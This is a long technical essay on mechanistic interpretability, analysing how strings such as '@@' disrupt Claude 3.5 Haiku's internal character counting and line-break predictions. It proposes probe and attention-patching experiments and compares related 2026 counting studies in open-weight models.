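Now suppose that `@@` is in the first line of the prompt, which is 49 characters long, and ends at the 20th character. A line-width head that measures from `@@` instead of the previous newline gets a width of 29. The character count in the last line still reaches 42 at "called".

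With a width of 29, there are −13 characters remaining. No word fits, so under the subtraction rule, Haiku should break the line. But the boundary heads respond most when the count is slightly below the width. When the count is 13 characters above the width, the two no longer match well, so the heads attend less to the newline. This weakens the signal that the line is nearly full and makes Haiku less likely to break it.

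This prediction is less certain than the one for a restarted count. Gurnee and colleagues describe how the boundary heads respond when there is still room on the line, but real documents also contain lines that are too long, for example because they contain a web address. Haiku may have another way to recognize that such a line should end. The ringing in the count representation could also create a weaker match at a larger distance, although converting scores into attention weights tends to suppress weak matches.

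A false width of 29 should also make a newline more likely earlier in the last line, after "number", 16 characters before "called". The count there is 26, so only 3 characters seem to remain, and the next word, "13", needs 4 with its space and comma. A count that restarts at a marker in the last line would not cause this early break.

How much one mismeasured line matters depends on how Haiku combines the lengths of earlier lines, which Gurnee and colleagues left open. With `@@` in the first line only, the two measured lengths would be 29 and 47. If Haiku uses the longest line, the width is 47, which leaves 5 characters after "called". That is still too few for "aluminum", so the prediction barely changes. If Haiku uses a simple average, the width is 38, and the count of 42 is already past it. Putting `@@` in just one earlier line could therefore help show which method Haiku uses.

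If a marker ended at the 20th character of both finished lines, the measured lengths would be 29 and 27, and both methods would give a width far below 42.

A marker near the start of the finished lines could have the opposite effect. If `@@` ended at the fifth character of both lines, their measured lengths would be 44 and 42. At most 2 characters would then seem to remain after "called", so Haiku would still break the line before "aluminum". But in the other version of the prompt, where the next word is "tin", Haiku should now wrongly predict a newline, because "tin" needs 4 characters with its space and fits at the true width but not at the false one. A restarted count can't explain this mistake because it would make the line seem to have more room.

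### When attention is divided

The calculations so far apply to a head that measures entirely from `@@` or entirely from the newline. In the altered aluminum prompt, the heads attended to both, so each head's output would blend two estimates.

On the simplified circle described earlier, where neighboring counts are 2 degrees apart, the vectors for 22 and 42 are 40 degrees apart. Their average points toward 32 and has 94% of the original length. A later component would probably treat this as a count of 32.

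Haiku's actual curve bends through six dimensions, so the average of two points on it generally lies off the curve. If the vectors for two counts were at right angles, an equal blend would have 71% of their length and match both equally well, but it might not be a good match for any count in between. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the nearest point on the curve as the model's estimate, and the length of the vector within the six dimensions as the model's confidence. A blend could therefore lower the model's confidence as well as change its estimate.

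Counting heads also blend information from the newline and other tokens in ordinary text, without losing the count. Each head in layer 0 produces outputs that lie close to a single straight line, and only the sum of several heads' outputs forms the curve. These outputs change together as a line of ordinary text gets longer, which keeps their sum near the curve.

If `@@` diverts attention more in some heads than in others, this coordination breaks down. One head's output might be typical of a count of 15 and another's of a count of 42, and their sum might not match any count. The heads in layer 1 take this sum as input and might correct the error or pass it on.

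The line width could be blended in the same way. If a line-width head split its attention equally between the newline and a marker at the 20th character of a 49-character line, its output would combine the representations of 49 and 29. Boundary heads depend on a close match between count and width, so blending either one could weaken their signal even if neither represented a specific wrong number.

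### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test these explanations by moving `@@` to different positions in the aluminum prompt while keeping every line the same length. The table shows what each explanation predicts, assuming that the heads measure mostly from the marker and that the line-width heads' error changes Haiku's overall estimate of the line width.

| Placement of `@@` | If the character count restarts | If earlier lines seem too short |
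|---|---|---|
| Last line only, at character 20 | A newline is less likely after "called" | No change |
| Last line only, moved from left to right | The effect grows, then levels off | No change |
| Both finished lines, at character 20 | No change | A newline is less likely after "called" and more likely after "number" |
| Both finished lines, at character 5, with "tin" as the next word | No change | Haiku wrongly predicts a newline after "called" |

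The predictions of no change assume that the newline at the start of the last line still separates it from earlier lines. If a counting head instead attended to a marker in an earlier line, it could count characters from both lines, making the total too high.

The string `@@@` could be used to test how general the heads' response is. Git puts it around the line numbers, instead of `@@`, when showing the result of merging two versions of a file. If the heads have learned to respond to hunk markers in general, `@@@` in prose should also draw their attention away from the newline. If they respond only to the token for `@@`, the result may depend on how the tokenizer divides `@@@`.

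The string `@@` might also draw the boundary heads' attention directly. Haiku stores line widths only at newline tokens, so a boundary head that attended to `@@` would get no width from it. Haiku would then be less likely to break the line even if both the count and the width were correct. Unlike the error from a restarted count, this error would not grow steadily as `@@` moved to the right, and it would not cause the early break after "number" expected from a false width of 29.

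## How large the effect is and which strings cause it

In the original aluminum prompt, Haiku correctly predicts a newline after "called" with a probability of 0.79. A figure in Gurnee and colleagues' paper shows the prediction after `@@` is inserted, but the text doesn't give its probability. Gurnee and colleagues do place `@@` in a small group of strings that have a much stronger effect than the rest.

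### What a drop from 0.79 means

A probability of 0.79 means odds of about 3.8 to 1 in favor of the newline. Dividing those odds by 3.8 would lower the newline's probability to 0.5. In a passage where Haiku gave the newline a probability of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, the same division would lower it only to 0.96, and the model would still break the line almost every time. The aluminum prompt therefore makes an effect easy to detect, but it is a poor guide to how often `@@` would cause a visible mistake in ordinary wrapped text.

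The prompt also has only two complete lines. In a longer document, most of the earlier lines would be unaltered, so a mismeasured line might matter less.

The line-breaking result comes from one prompt and one model, Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues measured Haiku's normal line-breaking on 200 prose passages wrapped at seven widths, from 20 to 140 characters. They could have inserted `@@` into these passages too, but they don't report doing so. Sinii and Balagansky repeated parts of the study in the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They list the newline predictions, the probes, the geometry and the individual features, but not the illusion.

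The effect could also be expressed in characters. The researchers could use their patching experiment on this prompt to find the substituted count that lowers the newline's probability as much as `@@` does. If that count were 30 instead of the true 42, for example, `@@` would have the same effect as a 12-character error. The paper doesn't attempt this conversion, which assumes that a wrong character count causes the drop.

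### Testing 180 strings

Almost any nonsense in the middle of a sentence could make a model's prediction of what comes next less certain. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether `@@` is unusual by inserting 180 two-character strings at the same two positions. Half were a repeated character, and half were two different characters.

Most strings had a moderate effect on the newline's probability, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. Any odd string would therefore probably cause some of the drop seen after `@@`. Comparing `@@` with a typical string from this test, rather than with the original probability of 0.79, would be a fairer way to measure its specific effect.

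Remaining the top prediction is a loose standard. The newline's probability could fall from 0.79 to 0.51 and still be higher than that of any other token. It could fall further and still be the highest if several other tokens shared the rest of the probability.

Position and number of characters can't explain why a few strings did much more damage than the others, because the researchers kept both the same. To add two characters to a line without making it longer, they had to change something else in the line, and that change could also affect the prediction. If they made the same change for every string, it can't explain the difference between strings either.

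The strings may still have differed in their number of tokens, since a common string such as `@@` could be one token and an unusual pair of characters could be two. The counting heads rely partly on the number of tokens, so an extra token might shift their estimate slightly without diverting their attention. The paper doesn't report how Haiku's tokenizer divides the 180 strings.

The test also didn't measure how the effect changes as the cause gets stronger. It varied the string but not its positions, so the results can't show whether the effect grows as a marker moves along the line. They also don't show whether one marker would be enough, or which of the two matters more.

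### The seven disruptive strings

A few strings substantially disrupted the newline prediction. Gurnee and colleagues list seven, most of which they describe as related to code or to delimiters, the characters that separate one piece of text from another:

- `@@`, the marker from git diffs
- `>>`, an operator in several programming languages, and a mark that some email programs put in front of text from earlier messages
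- `}}`, which closes nested blocks of code and placeholders in templates
- `||`, which means "or" in many programming languages
- two backticks, which can enclose code in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text
- a backtick followed by a comma, which occurs in Markdown when a comma comes after a piece of code
- `;|`, which has no common use of its own.

In the archival edition, Gurnee and colleagues print quotation marks where the original has backticks. The difference matters to anyone who wants to repeat the test, even though it looks like a typesetting change.

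Five of the seven pairs repeat a character, and two mix different characters. This is consistent with the researchers' finding of no clear difference between the two kinds across the whole test. If both kinds were equally likely to be disruptive, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than 40% of the time. Repetition alone is therefore unlikely to explain why `@@` works.

The test probably covered the repeated pairs much more thoroughly than the mixed ones. A standard US keyboard can produce 94 visible characters, counting capital and small letters separately, which form 94 repeated pairs and 8,742 mixed pairs. If the researchers used only these characters, they tested nearly all the repeated pairs but only about 1% of the mixed ones. If 2 of 90 randomly chosen mixed pairs were disruptive, that would suggest almost 200 disruptive mixed pairs in total, although the true number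 could be several times higher or lower.

On the same assumption, being associated with code is not enough to make a string disruptive. The strings `//`, `==`, `&&`, `##`, `{{` and `<<` are all common in code, but none is on the list. The researchers could have left out at most four of the 94 repeated pairs, so they must have tested at least two of these six.

Restarting a count after `>>` may make sense for a reason similar to the one for `@@`. Some email programs wrap a message when the sender writes it, then add marks to the start of each line when other people reply. A 72-character line becomes 75 characters long with `>>` and a space in front. Counting from after this prefix would recover the original width, but it would correct the count by only 3 characters, compared with 19 in the git example.

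The vertical bar may explain the effect of `||` and `;|`. Haiku's boundary heads also work on text in which bars separate the lines, so they might treat a bar in the middle of a sentence as the end of a line. These explanations are guesses, because the researchers report how the relevant heads treat `@@` in other kinds of text but not how they treat the other six strings.

`@@` is also the only one of the seven that the researchers singled out in advance. A string chosen at random from the 180 would have had a 4% chance of being one of the seven. A random code delimiter would probably have had a better chance, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 180 strings were delimiters.

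### Attention and the newline's probability

If `@@` works by distracting the counting heads, other strings that distract them should also make a newline less likely. Gurnee and colleagues found that the two effects were correlated across their 180 strings. Many of the strings that strongly affected the newline's probability, especially those related to code, also substantially changed the heads' attention. Some may not have, and any string that disrupted the newline prediction without distracting the heads would need a different explanation.

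The researchers don't report a correlation coefficient, which would measure the strength of the relationship on a scale from −1 to 1. Even a high coefficient could come from a handful of strings. Suppose distraction were unrelated to the newline's probability among 173 of the 180 strings, but the other seven were five standard deviations above the average of the rest on both measures. The correlation across all 180 would still be about 0.48.

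Recalculating the correlation without the seven most disruptive strings would help test whether distraction causes the error. If it does, ordinary strings that draw slightly more attention should also tend to make the newline slightly less likely. If the correlation disappeared, the evidence would consist of a few unusual strings that both draw attention and make the newline less likely.

A correlation also can't establish that the distraction causes the drop, because some other property of delimiters could cause both.

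### Asking Haiku which line is shorter

In the aluminum prompt, Haiku compares lengths only as a step toward predicting the next token, so a newline could become less likely for reasons unrelated to length. For example, `@@` might make the passage look more like code, where a line break before "aluminum" would be less natural.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the effect more directly by asking Haiku a multiple-choice question about which of two pieces of text was shorter. When they inserted `@@` into one of them, Haiku switched its answer to that one. Haiku was choosing between two options, so a general effect of `@@` on newlines can't explain the change.

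The result did not depend on the order of the options. A model that can't determine the answer might favor the first or last option, and swapping the options would then change which text it chose.

Haiku's choice depended on how much text came after the `@@` marker. When that text was longer than the whole of the other option, Haiku chose the other option as the shorter one.

To see why this reversal is informative, suppose that the marked text has *a* characters before `@@` and *b* characters after it, while the other text has *c* characters. The full length of the marked text is *a* + 2 + *b*. A model that measures all of it should call it shorter when

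*a* + 2 + *b* < *c*.

A model that starts measuring after `@@` should call it shorter when

*b* < *c*.

When *c* lies between *b* and *a* + 2 + *b*, the two methods give different answers, and counting from the marker makes the longer text seem shorter. When *b* is greater than *c*, both methods correctly identify the other text as shorter.

The reversed answer is therefore correct, and a model with no illusion would give it too, but it rules out two other explanations for the effect of `@@`. If `@@` merely made Haiku favor the option that contained it, more text after the marker would not change the choice. If `@@` left Haiku unable to compare lengths, its answers should not depend so regularly on that text.

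This makes the reversal the best behavioral evidence that Haiku starts measuring at `@@`. A missing newline in the aluminum prompt is much less specific, because it could result from a restarted character count, a line width that is too small, or a weaker signal from the boundary heads.

The choice would also reverse if `@@` made any text seem shorter by a fixed amount, such as 15 characters, provided the marked text was long enough. The reversal therefore doesn't establish that the measurement starts exactly at the marker. The table uses invented lengths and an unmarked text of 30 characters to show which text Haiku would call shorter under each explanation.

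| Characters before `@@` | Characters after `@@` | Full length | If Haiku starts at `@@` | If `@@` removes 15 characters | If Haiku always favors the marked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 20 | 40 | Marked | Marked | Marked |
| 18 | 35 | 55 | Unmarked | Unmarked | Marked |
| 38 | 20 | 60 | Marked | Unmarked | Marked |
| 3 | 35 | 40 | Unmarked | Marked | Marked |

The unmarked text is actually shorter in every row. The first two rows match the reported pattern, which rules out the explanation in the last column but fits the other two. The third and fourth rows would distinguish between those two by changing the amount of text before the marker. Gurnee and colleagues describe only the effect of text after the marker.

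It would also help to know exactly where the model's choice reverses. If the marked text had 18 characters before `@@` and the unmarked text had 30 characters, a model that measured the marked text correctly would change its choice when the text after `@@` reached 10 characters. A model that started measuring at `@@` would change at 30, and one whose estimate was halfway between these two measurements would change at 20.

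In the published result, Haiku chooses the other option once the text after `@@` is the longer of the two, so the reversal could occur at 30 characters or somewhat earlier. Adding text after the marker one character at a time would locate the reversal and provide the missing dose-response measurement. The researchers don't say how many pairs of texts they compared, so it is unclear how consistent the pattern is.

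The direct question may involve different attention heads from the aluminum prompt. Both pieces of text are complete by the time Haiku answers, so comparing them might depend more on the line-width heads, which measure finished lines, than on the running character count. The researchers report attention patterns for the altered aluminum prompt but not for the direct question.

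## Whether the internal count is wrong or only the answer

When `@@` makes Haiku miss a line break, the mistake could arise at any of three points:

- Haiku forms a wrong estimate of a length.
- Haiku forms the right estimate, but the estimate doesn't reach the components that need it.
- The right estimates reach those components, but Haiku compares them wrongly or makes the wrong decision about the newline.

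Under the definition given earlier, `@@` causes an illusion only if Haiku forms a wrong estimate of the character count or the line width.

Researchers can tell these cases apart by comparing probe readings with and without `@@` at several stages. The table shows the expected readings for the aluminum prompt, where the true width is 50. It assumes that `@@` ends at the 20th character of each affected line. The width reading comes from the last newline, and the others come from "called".

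| What goes wrong | Character count | Line width | Characters remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 | 50 | 8 |
| The count restarts at `@@` | 22 | 50 | 28 |
| Haiku measures earlier lines from `@@` | 42 | Below 30 | Below zero, or unclear |
| The right count doesn't reach the boundary heads | 42 | 50 | Wrong or unclear |
| The final decision fails | 42 | 50 | 8 |

Any of these faults could make the newline less likely, so Haiku's output alone can't identify the cause.

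Gurnee and colleagues had already trained the probes needed for these readings: 150 for the character count, 150 for the line width and another set for the characters remaining. But for the aluminum prompt with `@@` inserted, their text describes only the shift in attention and the disrupted newline prediction, with no probe readings. The idea that a wrong estimate of length connects the two is therefore an inference.

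The inference is reasonable, because the distracted heads help produce these estimates and `@@` also changes which of two texts Haiku picks as shorter. But other heads also contribute to the estimates and could limit the error. It's also unclear which estimate to check. The published attention pattern comes from a head that normally attends from one newline to the previous one, which suggests it measures line width. A researcher who read only the character count at "called" might find the correct 42 and wrongly conclude there was no illusion.

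### Right counts behind wrong answers

Several studies from 2026 examined models' internal states during other counting tasks and found that a wrong answer is weak evidence of a wrong internal count. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave five small open-weight models the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and asked how many times it appeared. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Two larger Qwen2.5 models answered correctly.

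Venkatesh then trained linear probes on lists of 3 to 15 repeated words. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probes had an R² above 0.99 at every layer after the embeddings, including the layer where the model settles on 8. In the other two failing models, R² was between 0.95 and 0.98 at the layers that write the wrong answer.

Venkatesh looked for the source of the wrong answers with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the residual stream partway through the network. This shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. In Llama-3.2-1B, the top-ranked number changes from 12 to 8 at a single MLP, seven-eighths of the way through. The other two failing models also settle on their wrong answers at a late MLP.

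Venkatesh concludes that these MLPs overwrite a correct count. The evidence is strongest for Llama-3.2-3B, where Venkatesh replaced the late MLP's output with its average output on lists of different words, then tested lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 repeated words. The model answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14, all within one of the right number.

Llama-3.2-1B fits the conclusion less well. Setting its late MLP's output to zero never produced a correct answer. Before that MLP, the logit lens also gave 12 for every tested list of 8 to 15 words. A probe could recover the right count, but the model's own output step could not yet.

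*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in seven larger models. Each model had to say how many items were in a list of 3 to 15 common words, and accuracy ranged from 30% to 89%. When a model answered wrongly, a probe on its last layer still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. On the same errors, a probe trained to recover the model's own answer succeeded only 40% to 76% of the time.

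Two models can also make the same error for different reasons. Qwen 32B and Gemma 27B both tended to give an even number when the list had an odd number of items. Ait Hou and colleagues multiplied the output of a late MLP by −0.5, which corrected about 20% of the odd-length errors in Qwen 32B but only 5.5% in Gemma 27B. Even in Qwen, the change made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. A second model that missed line breaks after `@@` would therefore not necessarily have the same fault as Haiku.

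Letter counting shows that a model can have more than one fault. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how many times a letter appeared in a word. The correct answers were evenly split among 1, 2 and 3, and the models did little better than chance.

In Qwen2.5-3B, probes for the letter's count were more than 90% accurate at individual tokens in the early layers. Their accuracy stayed above 80% at the end of the word but fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer, so some of the information is lost before then. The last two layers then shift probability from the right answer to the model's usual answer, 1. The final layer's attention heads account for about 9% of the probability, its MLP for about 8% and the MLP before it for about 4%.

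### Whether the model uses the count a probe finds

These studies depend on probes, and a probe can find a count that the model doesn't use. *RepProbe* (2026), which tests whether models can count repeated actions in videos, gives a reason to trust linear probes. A model's output step is also linear, so any count that a linear probe can read is available to that step too. In two models, probes came within one of the true count on 92% and 94% of synthetic clips with few repetitions, while the models' own answers did so on 54% and 58%.

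This argument shows that the output step could read the count, but not that it has learned to. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) traces some counting failures to this problem. The count is present, but the output step is poorly aligned with the direction that encodes it. The proposed repair changes only nine rows of the output matrix. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) finds that in models that process images and text, probes for the true count peak in accuracy at earlier layers than probes for the model's answer. This order is consistent with an error that arises after the count has formed, but it doesn't show which count the later layers use.

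A probe can also detect something that varies with the count instead of the count itself. In Venkatesh's repeated-word lists, each additional word makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe that detected only prompt length could score as well as one that detected the count. Each model's probes also used only 13 repeated-word prompts.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, separated count from length by mixing the target item with other items. In six open-weight models, their probes read the two quantities along nearly perpendicular directions. But the count readings were exactly right only 19% to 29% of the time, and within one of the true count 43% to 86% of the time. In three of the six models, the model's answers were exactly right more often than the probe's readings. Because the readable count is this imprecise, a faulty output step can't be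 the whole explanation for wrong answers.

Dai and Fan also tested whether changing the count would change the answer, this time using lists of identical items. Editing the count at the last token of the prompt had almost no effect. They then shifted the count about midway through the network, at every item from a chosen point in the list onward. In three models, the answer moved by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item they shifted the count by. Shifts of the same size in a random direction mostly had little effect or moved the answer the other way.

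The other three models barely responded to the edits, even though probes could read the count in them too. Perhaps those models use the count at layers the researchers didn't edit, or get it another way.

This question is easier to test in Haiku than in these three models, because patching Haiku's six count directions changes where it breaks a line. A probe for the `@@` experiment should therefore read only those six directions. A probe that read the whole residual stream might recover the right count from information that the boundary heads don't use.

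### When the count itself is poor

In long texts, the error can arise as the model forms its count. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, scattered short records through long passages and asked models how many there were. When the models answered without reasoning first, median accuracy in 1,000-token passages fell from 100% with 3 records to 30% with 10 and 0% with 20.

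The researchers examined two of the models on passages of about 10,000 tokens. Linear probes at the end of each record predicted how many records had appeared so far with an R² of 0.91 in Qwen3-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, but a classifier identified the exact number only 46% and 40% of the time. Activations for neighboring counts overlap, so a later step that reads them would often get the wrong number. In a comparison on passages with ten records, the classifier was right 98% of the time when Qwen3-8B listed the records in its reasoning.

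This kind of blur is random error. It would be an illusion only if some cue pushed the count in a consistent direction. Separators between items are one candidate. According to Dai and Fan, earlier work by Hasani and colleagues located an internal counter that updates with each item and uses separators as a shortcut. Dai and Fan found that one leading model could reliably count up to 89 letters separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs. They measured the model's answers in this comparison, so the section signs may have disrupted the internal count or only a later step.

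Venkatesh found that replacing the spaces between repeated words with commas, newlines or vertical bars corrected Llama-3.2-3B's answer from 14 to 10. With spaces, the late MLP favored the wrong answer over the right one, and any of the three replacements reversed this. A short symbol can therefore change an answer about quantity by affecting a very late layer. `@@` could work the same way, although its effect on Haiku's counting heads makes an early fault more likely.

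The late faults in these studies may also have no equivalent in line-breaking. These models have to turn their counts into numbers, and some tend to output particular numbers regardless of the count. When Haiku decides whether to break a line, it outputs a newline or the next word, not its character count. Its boundary heads use the count about a third of the way through the network. If `@@` disrupted line-breaking but left the estimates intact, it would have to interfere with the boundary heads or the final decision.

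### Reading Haiku's estimates under @@

To find out which step fails, researchers could start with a large set of wrapped passages and prepare three versions of each:

- one with no inserted string
- one with `@@`
- one with an ordinary pair of characters in the same positions, chosen because it had only a typical effect in the test of 180 strings.

Every line would have the same length in all three versions, and the ordinary pair would serve as the baseline for `@@`.

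The researchers should train the probes only on passages with no inserted strings. In those passages the true count and Haiku's estimate nearly always agree, so a probe that learns to predict one also learns to predict the other. The two may differ in passages with `@@`, and a probe trained on the true counts of those passages could learn to compensate for the marker. It could then output 42 even if the boundary heads received 22. If the probes are also wrong on passages with the ordinary pair, inserted text may be distorting the probes more than Haiku's estimates.

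The probes also need to cover the whole range of possible errors. When Ait Hou and colleagues trained probes on lists of 3 to 10 items, the probes predicted about 10 for all longer lists. Haiku's existing probes for characters remaining cover only distances below 40, so they could not correctly measure the 43 characters that would seem to remain if the count restarted at a marker ending at character 35.

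Noise should not be a serious obstacle. The count probes have a typical error of about five characters, while a restart at the 20th character would change the count by 20. If the errors were independent, averaging over 100 passages would reduce the random error to about half a character, which is small enough to detect a partial shift of two or three characters.

The 150 count probes assign a probability to each possible count, so they can show more than the average error. A single peak near 22 would suggest the count had restarted. Peaks near both 22 and 42 would suggest some heads were measuring from the marker and others from the newline. A flat spread would mean Haiku had no clear estimate, which might disrupt its newline prediction without making the line seem shorter.

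### Restoring the original attention

A wrong reading would show that `@@` changes Haiku's estimate, but not that the change in attention is responsible. To test this, researchers could leave `@@` in the text and make the distracted heads use the attention weights they had in the version with the ordinary pair.

Blocking attention to `@@` would be less precise than copying the attention weights from a matched passage. Suppose a head normally puts 0.8 of its attention on the newline and 0.2 on other tokens, but with `@@` present it puts 0.5 on the newline, 0.3 on `@@` and 0.2 on the others. If researchers removed the marker's share and scaled up the rest to sum to one, the newline would get 0.71 and the others 0.29, instead of the original 0.8 and 0.2. Copying the weights avoids this problem, as long as both versions of the passage have the same number of tokens.

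The result would depend on both the probe readings and the newline:

| Reading of the count and width | Prediction of the newline | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to normal | Returns to normal | The distraction causes the wrong estimate and the missed line break |
| Returns to normal | Remains disrupted | The distraction causes the wrong estimate, but `@@` also disrupts a later step |
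| Remains wrong | Remains disrupted | `@@` changes the estimate through other heads or through MLPs |
| Was never wrong | Returns to normal | The heads affect the newline without changing these estimates |

Only the first two results would confirm that distracted attention creates an illusion. The third would still show an illusion, but one with a different cause.

Researchers should repeat the test on an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. Shan and colleagues made a similar comparison in Qwen3-8B. Disabling the heads that collect records changed the model's answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count, compared with 4.0% for random heads.

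The recovery may be only partial, so it needs a scale. Datta and colleagues used one in their patching experiments that also works here:

recovery = (restored − disrupted) / (normal − disrupted).

A value of 0 means the intervention did nothing, and 1 means it removed the whole effect. For line breaks, each term could be the log odds of a newline. If the newline's probability is 0.65 with the ordinary pair, 0.30 with `@@` and 0.60 after researchers restore the attention, the recovery is 85%. If they used the original prompt's probability of 0.79 as the normal value, the recovery would be only 58%, because restoring the heads' attention can't undo the general effect of an odd string.

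Restoring attention changes everything that the heads copy, and at least one line-width head also carries information unrelated to line length. A further test would therefore leave the attention distracted and correct only the estimate. If the probes read a count of 22 at "called", the researchers could adapt their earlier patching method:

patched activation = activation with `@@` − μ(22) + μ(42).

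If correcting the count restored the newline, the wrong count would be enough to explain the missed line break. If the line width was wrong, researchers could correct it at the earlier newline where Haiku stores it. If both estimates were correct and the newline was still missing, the fault would be in the comparison between them or in the decision to break the line.

The researchers could also run the attention test in reverse, taking the distracted heads' weights from the `@@` version and imposing them on the version with the ordinary pair. If distraction alone causes the illusion, Haiku should then misestimate the length and miss the line break even though the passage doesn't contain `@@`.

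## Whether open-weight models would make the same mistake

All the published results on `@@` come from Claude 3.5 Haiku. No one appears to have published a test of `@@`, or any similar string, in any other model, including newer Claude models. Haiku's weights are private, so only Anthropic can examine its attention heads, but anyone can examine those of an open-weight model.

Outsiders could still run part of the test on a newer Claude model by asking it which of two pieces of text is shorter, with `@@` inserted into one of them. The model would have to answer immediately, because if it reasoned first, it could count the characters one by one.

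Researchers have tested whether several open-weight models can wrap text and whether they keep an internal character count. They have not yet looked for attention heads that `@@` distracts in these models.

### Which models can wrap text

Sinii and Balagansky took 1,000 documents from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and wrapped them at 150 characters. They checked whether each model's top prediction at the end of each line was a newline. In some models, they also trained a linear probe at every layer to read the character count.

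| Model | Newlines predicted | Layer where the probe worked best | R² at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.3% to 19.7%, depending on size | 6 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 |

Size alone can't explain these results. The largest GPT-2 model has about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Pythia-410m has 410 million, yet it predicted more than three times as many of the newlines.

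Training data is a more likely explanation. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit. The Pythia models learned from the Pile, which has much more fixed-width text, such as source code and emails. Gurnee and colleagues cite Michaud and colleagues, who identified line-breaking as one of the 400 leading behaviors of a Pythia model with only 70 million parameters.

Size matters within a model family. Pythia's accuracy rose from 36.1% to 63.8% between 160 million and 410 million parameters, and Qwen3's rose from 39.0% at 0.6 billion to more than 60% at 1.7 billion and above. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in architecture and tokenizer as well as training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Training the same architecture on both datasets would be a cleaner test.

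### A count without correct line breaks

The probes worked about equally well in the two Pythia models, although the larger one predicted far more newlines. The smaller model therefore seems to have a similar count but to use it less. It may be worse at predicting the next word, or at comparing the count with the line width.

Line breaks can reveal the illusion only if the model can wrap text. Where a line should end, the GPT-2 models give all tokens containing a newline a combined probability of only 0.05 to 0.10, so there is almost no line-breaking behavior for `@@` to disrupt. If `@@` had no effect on GPT-2's line breaks, that would not count against the explanation of what happens in Haiku.

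In Pythia-160m, `@@` might shift the internal character count even if the line breaks barely changed, so researchers would have to look for the shift with a probe.

The stronger models also give newlines a lower probability than Haiku did in the aluminum prompt. The average at the correct positions was 0.575 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.550 for Qwen3-8B, compared with Haiku's 0.79. At these levels, almost any inserted string might stop the newline from being the top prediction.

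Researchers could use only passages where the model predicts the newline in the unaltered text. But in some of those passages the newline would be only slightly more likely than the alternatives, so almost any change to the text would tend to change the prediction. Inserting an ordinary pair of characters into the same passages would show how much of the drop in newline predictions comes from selecting passages this way.

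The width of 150 characters may also make the models look weaker than they would on the aluminum prompt, whose implied width is 50. Todd and colleagues found that the errors of Llama-3.1-8B grow with line width.

### Finding the heads in another model

In Haiku, a probe can read the count almost perfectly after the second layer. In the seven open-weight models that Sinii and Balagansky probed, the best layer for reading the count ranged from 3 to 18.

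If these models do most of their counting in later layers, `@@` might affect them less, even if they were trained on as many diffs as Haiku was. Heads in later layers can use context, so they could learn to attend to `@@` only in diffs.

However, the layer where a probe works best may not be where the model counts. In Gemma 3 4B the probe worked best at layer 18, but heads in earlier layers could have built up the count and passed it on. A researcher who looked for distracted heads only around layer 18 could miss the ones that matter.

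Head labels don't carry over between models either. Training starts from random weights, and models have different numbers of layers and heads, so Haiku's L0H1 has no counterpart with the same label in Gemma. Researchers can instead look for heads that behave like Haiku's counting and line-width heads.

At least one later part of the mechanism seems to recur. Dunefsky and colleagues found three heads in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that compare the current position with a target length. Their combined output is largest just before the target. The curves for position and target length line up much as those for the count and the line width do in Haiku's boundary heads.

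When earlier strings in the prompt set the target length, these heads get it by attending to the strings' closing marks, which were backticks in one set of prompts. A pair of backticks is also one of the seven strings that strongly disrupted Haiku's newline prediction, so backticks may be a better candidate than `@@` for an illusion in this Llama model. The three heads also share one set of keys, so a string whose key resembled a closing mark's could distract all three at once.

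This evidence concerns heads that compare lengths, but the heads that `@@` distracts in Haiku help to measure lengths. No one has yet described measuring heads in an open-weight model in comparable detail.

### Improving the count through training

Todd and colleagues tested whether a more accurate internal count would improve line-breaking in Llama-3.1-8B. They wrapped 300 documents at widths of up to 300 characters and measured how far the model's first predicted newline was from the correct position, allowing for the length of the next word.

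The mean error was 13.5 characters. About two-thirds of the first predicted newlines were in a valid place, but some of the others came 40 to 100 characters too early, which raised the average. The mean error was 32.9 characters when the model had only one to three complete lines to learn the width from. The aluminum prompt has two, so a test of `@@` in Llama should use longer passages.

The researchers then trained small additions to the first six layers and left the original weights unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning, which rewards correct predictions of the next token, reduced the error to 4.6 characters.

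A different kind of training made no use of the model's predictions. It adjusted the activations at layer 5 so that the average for each character count v moved toward a point on an ideal helix:

(cos(2πv/155), sin(2πv/155), v/155).

The first two coordinates go around a circle once every 155 characters, and the third rises steadily. This training reduced the error to 7.3 characters. Once a passage had at least five complete lines, the error was within about 0.4 characters of the error from ordinary fine-tuning.

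The helix accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Training the model to represent the count as a plain number that a probe could read gave an error of 7.9 characters. Training toward a helix in three randomly chosen directions reduced the error to 10.6, almost half of the full improvement. Ordinary fine-tuning achieved the lowest error but barely changed how closely the activations followed the ideal helix (R² rose from 0.69 to 0.73, compared with 0.93 after training on the helix).

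### What ablation and patching showed

In the original Llama model, deleting the three directions that carry most of the variation linked to the count raised the error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters at a width of 150.

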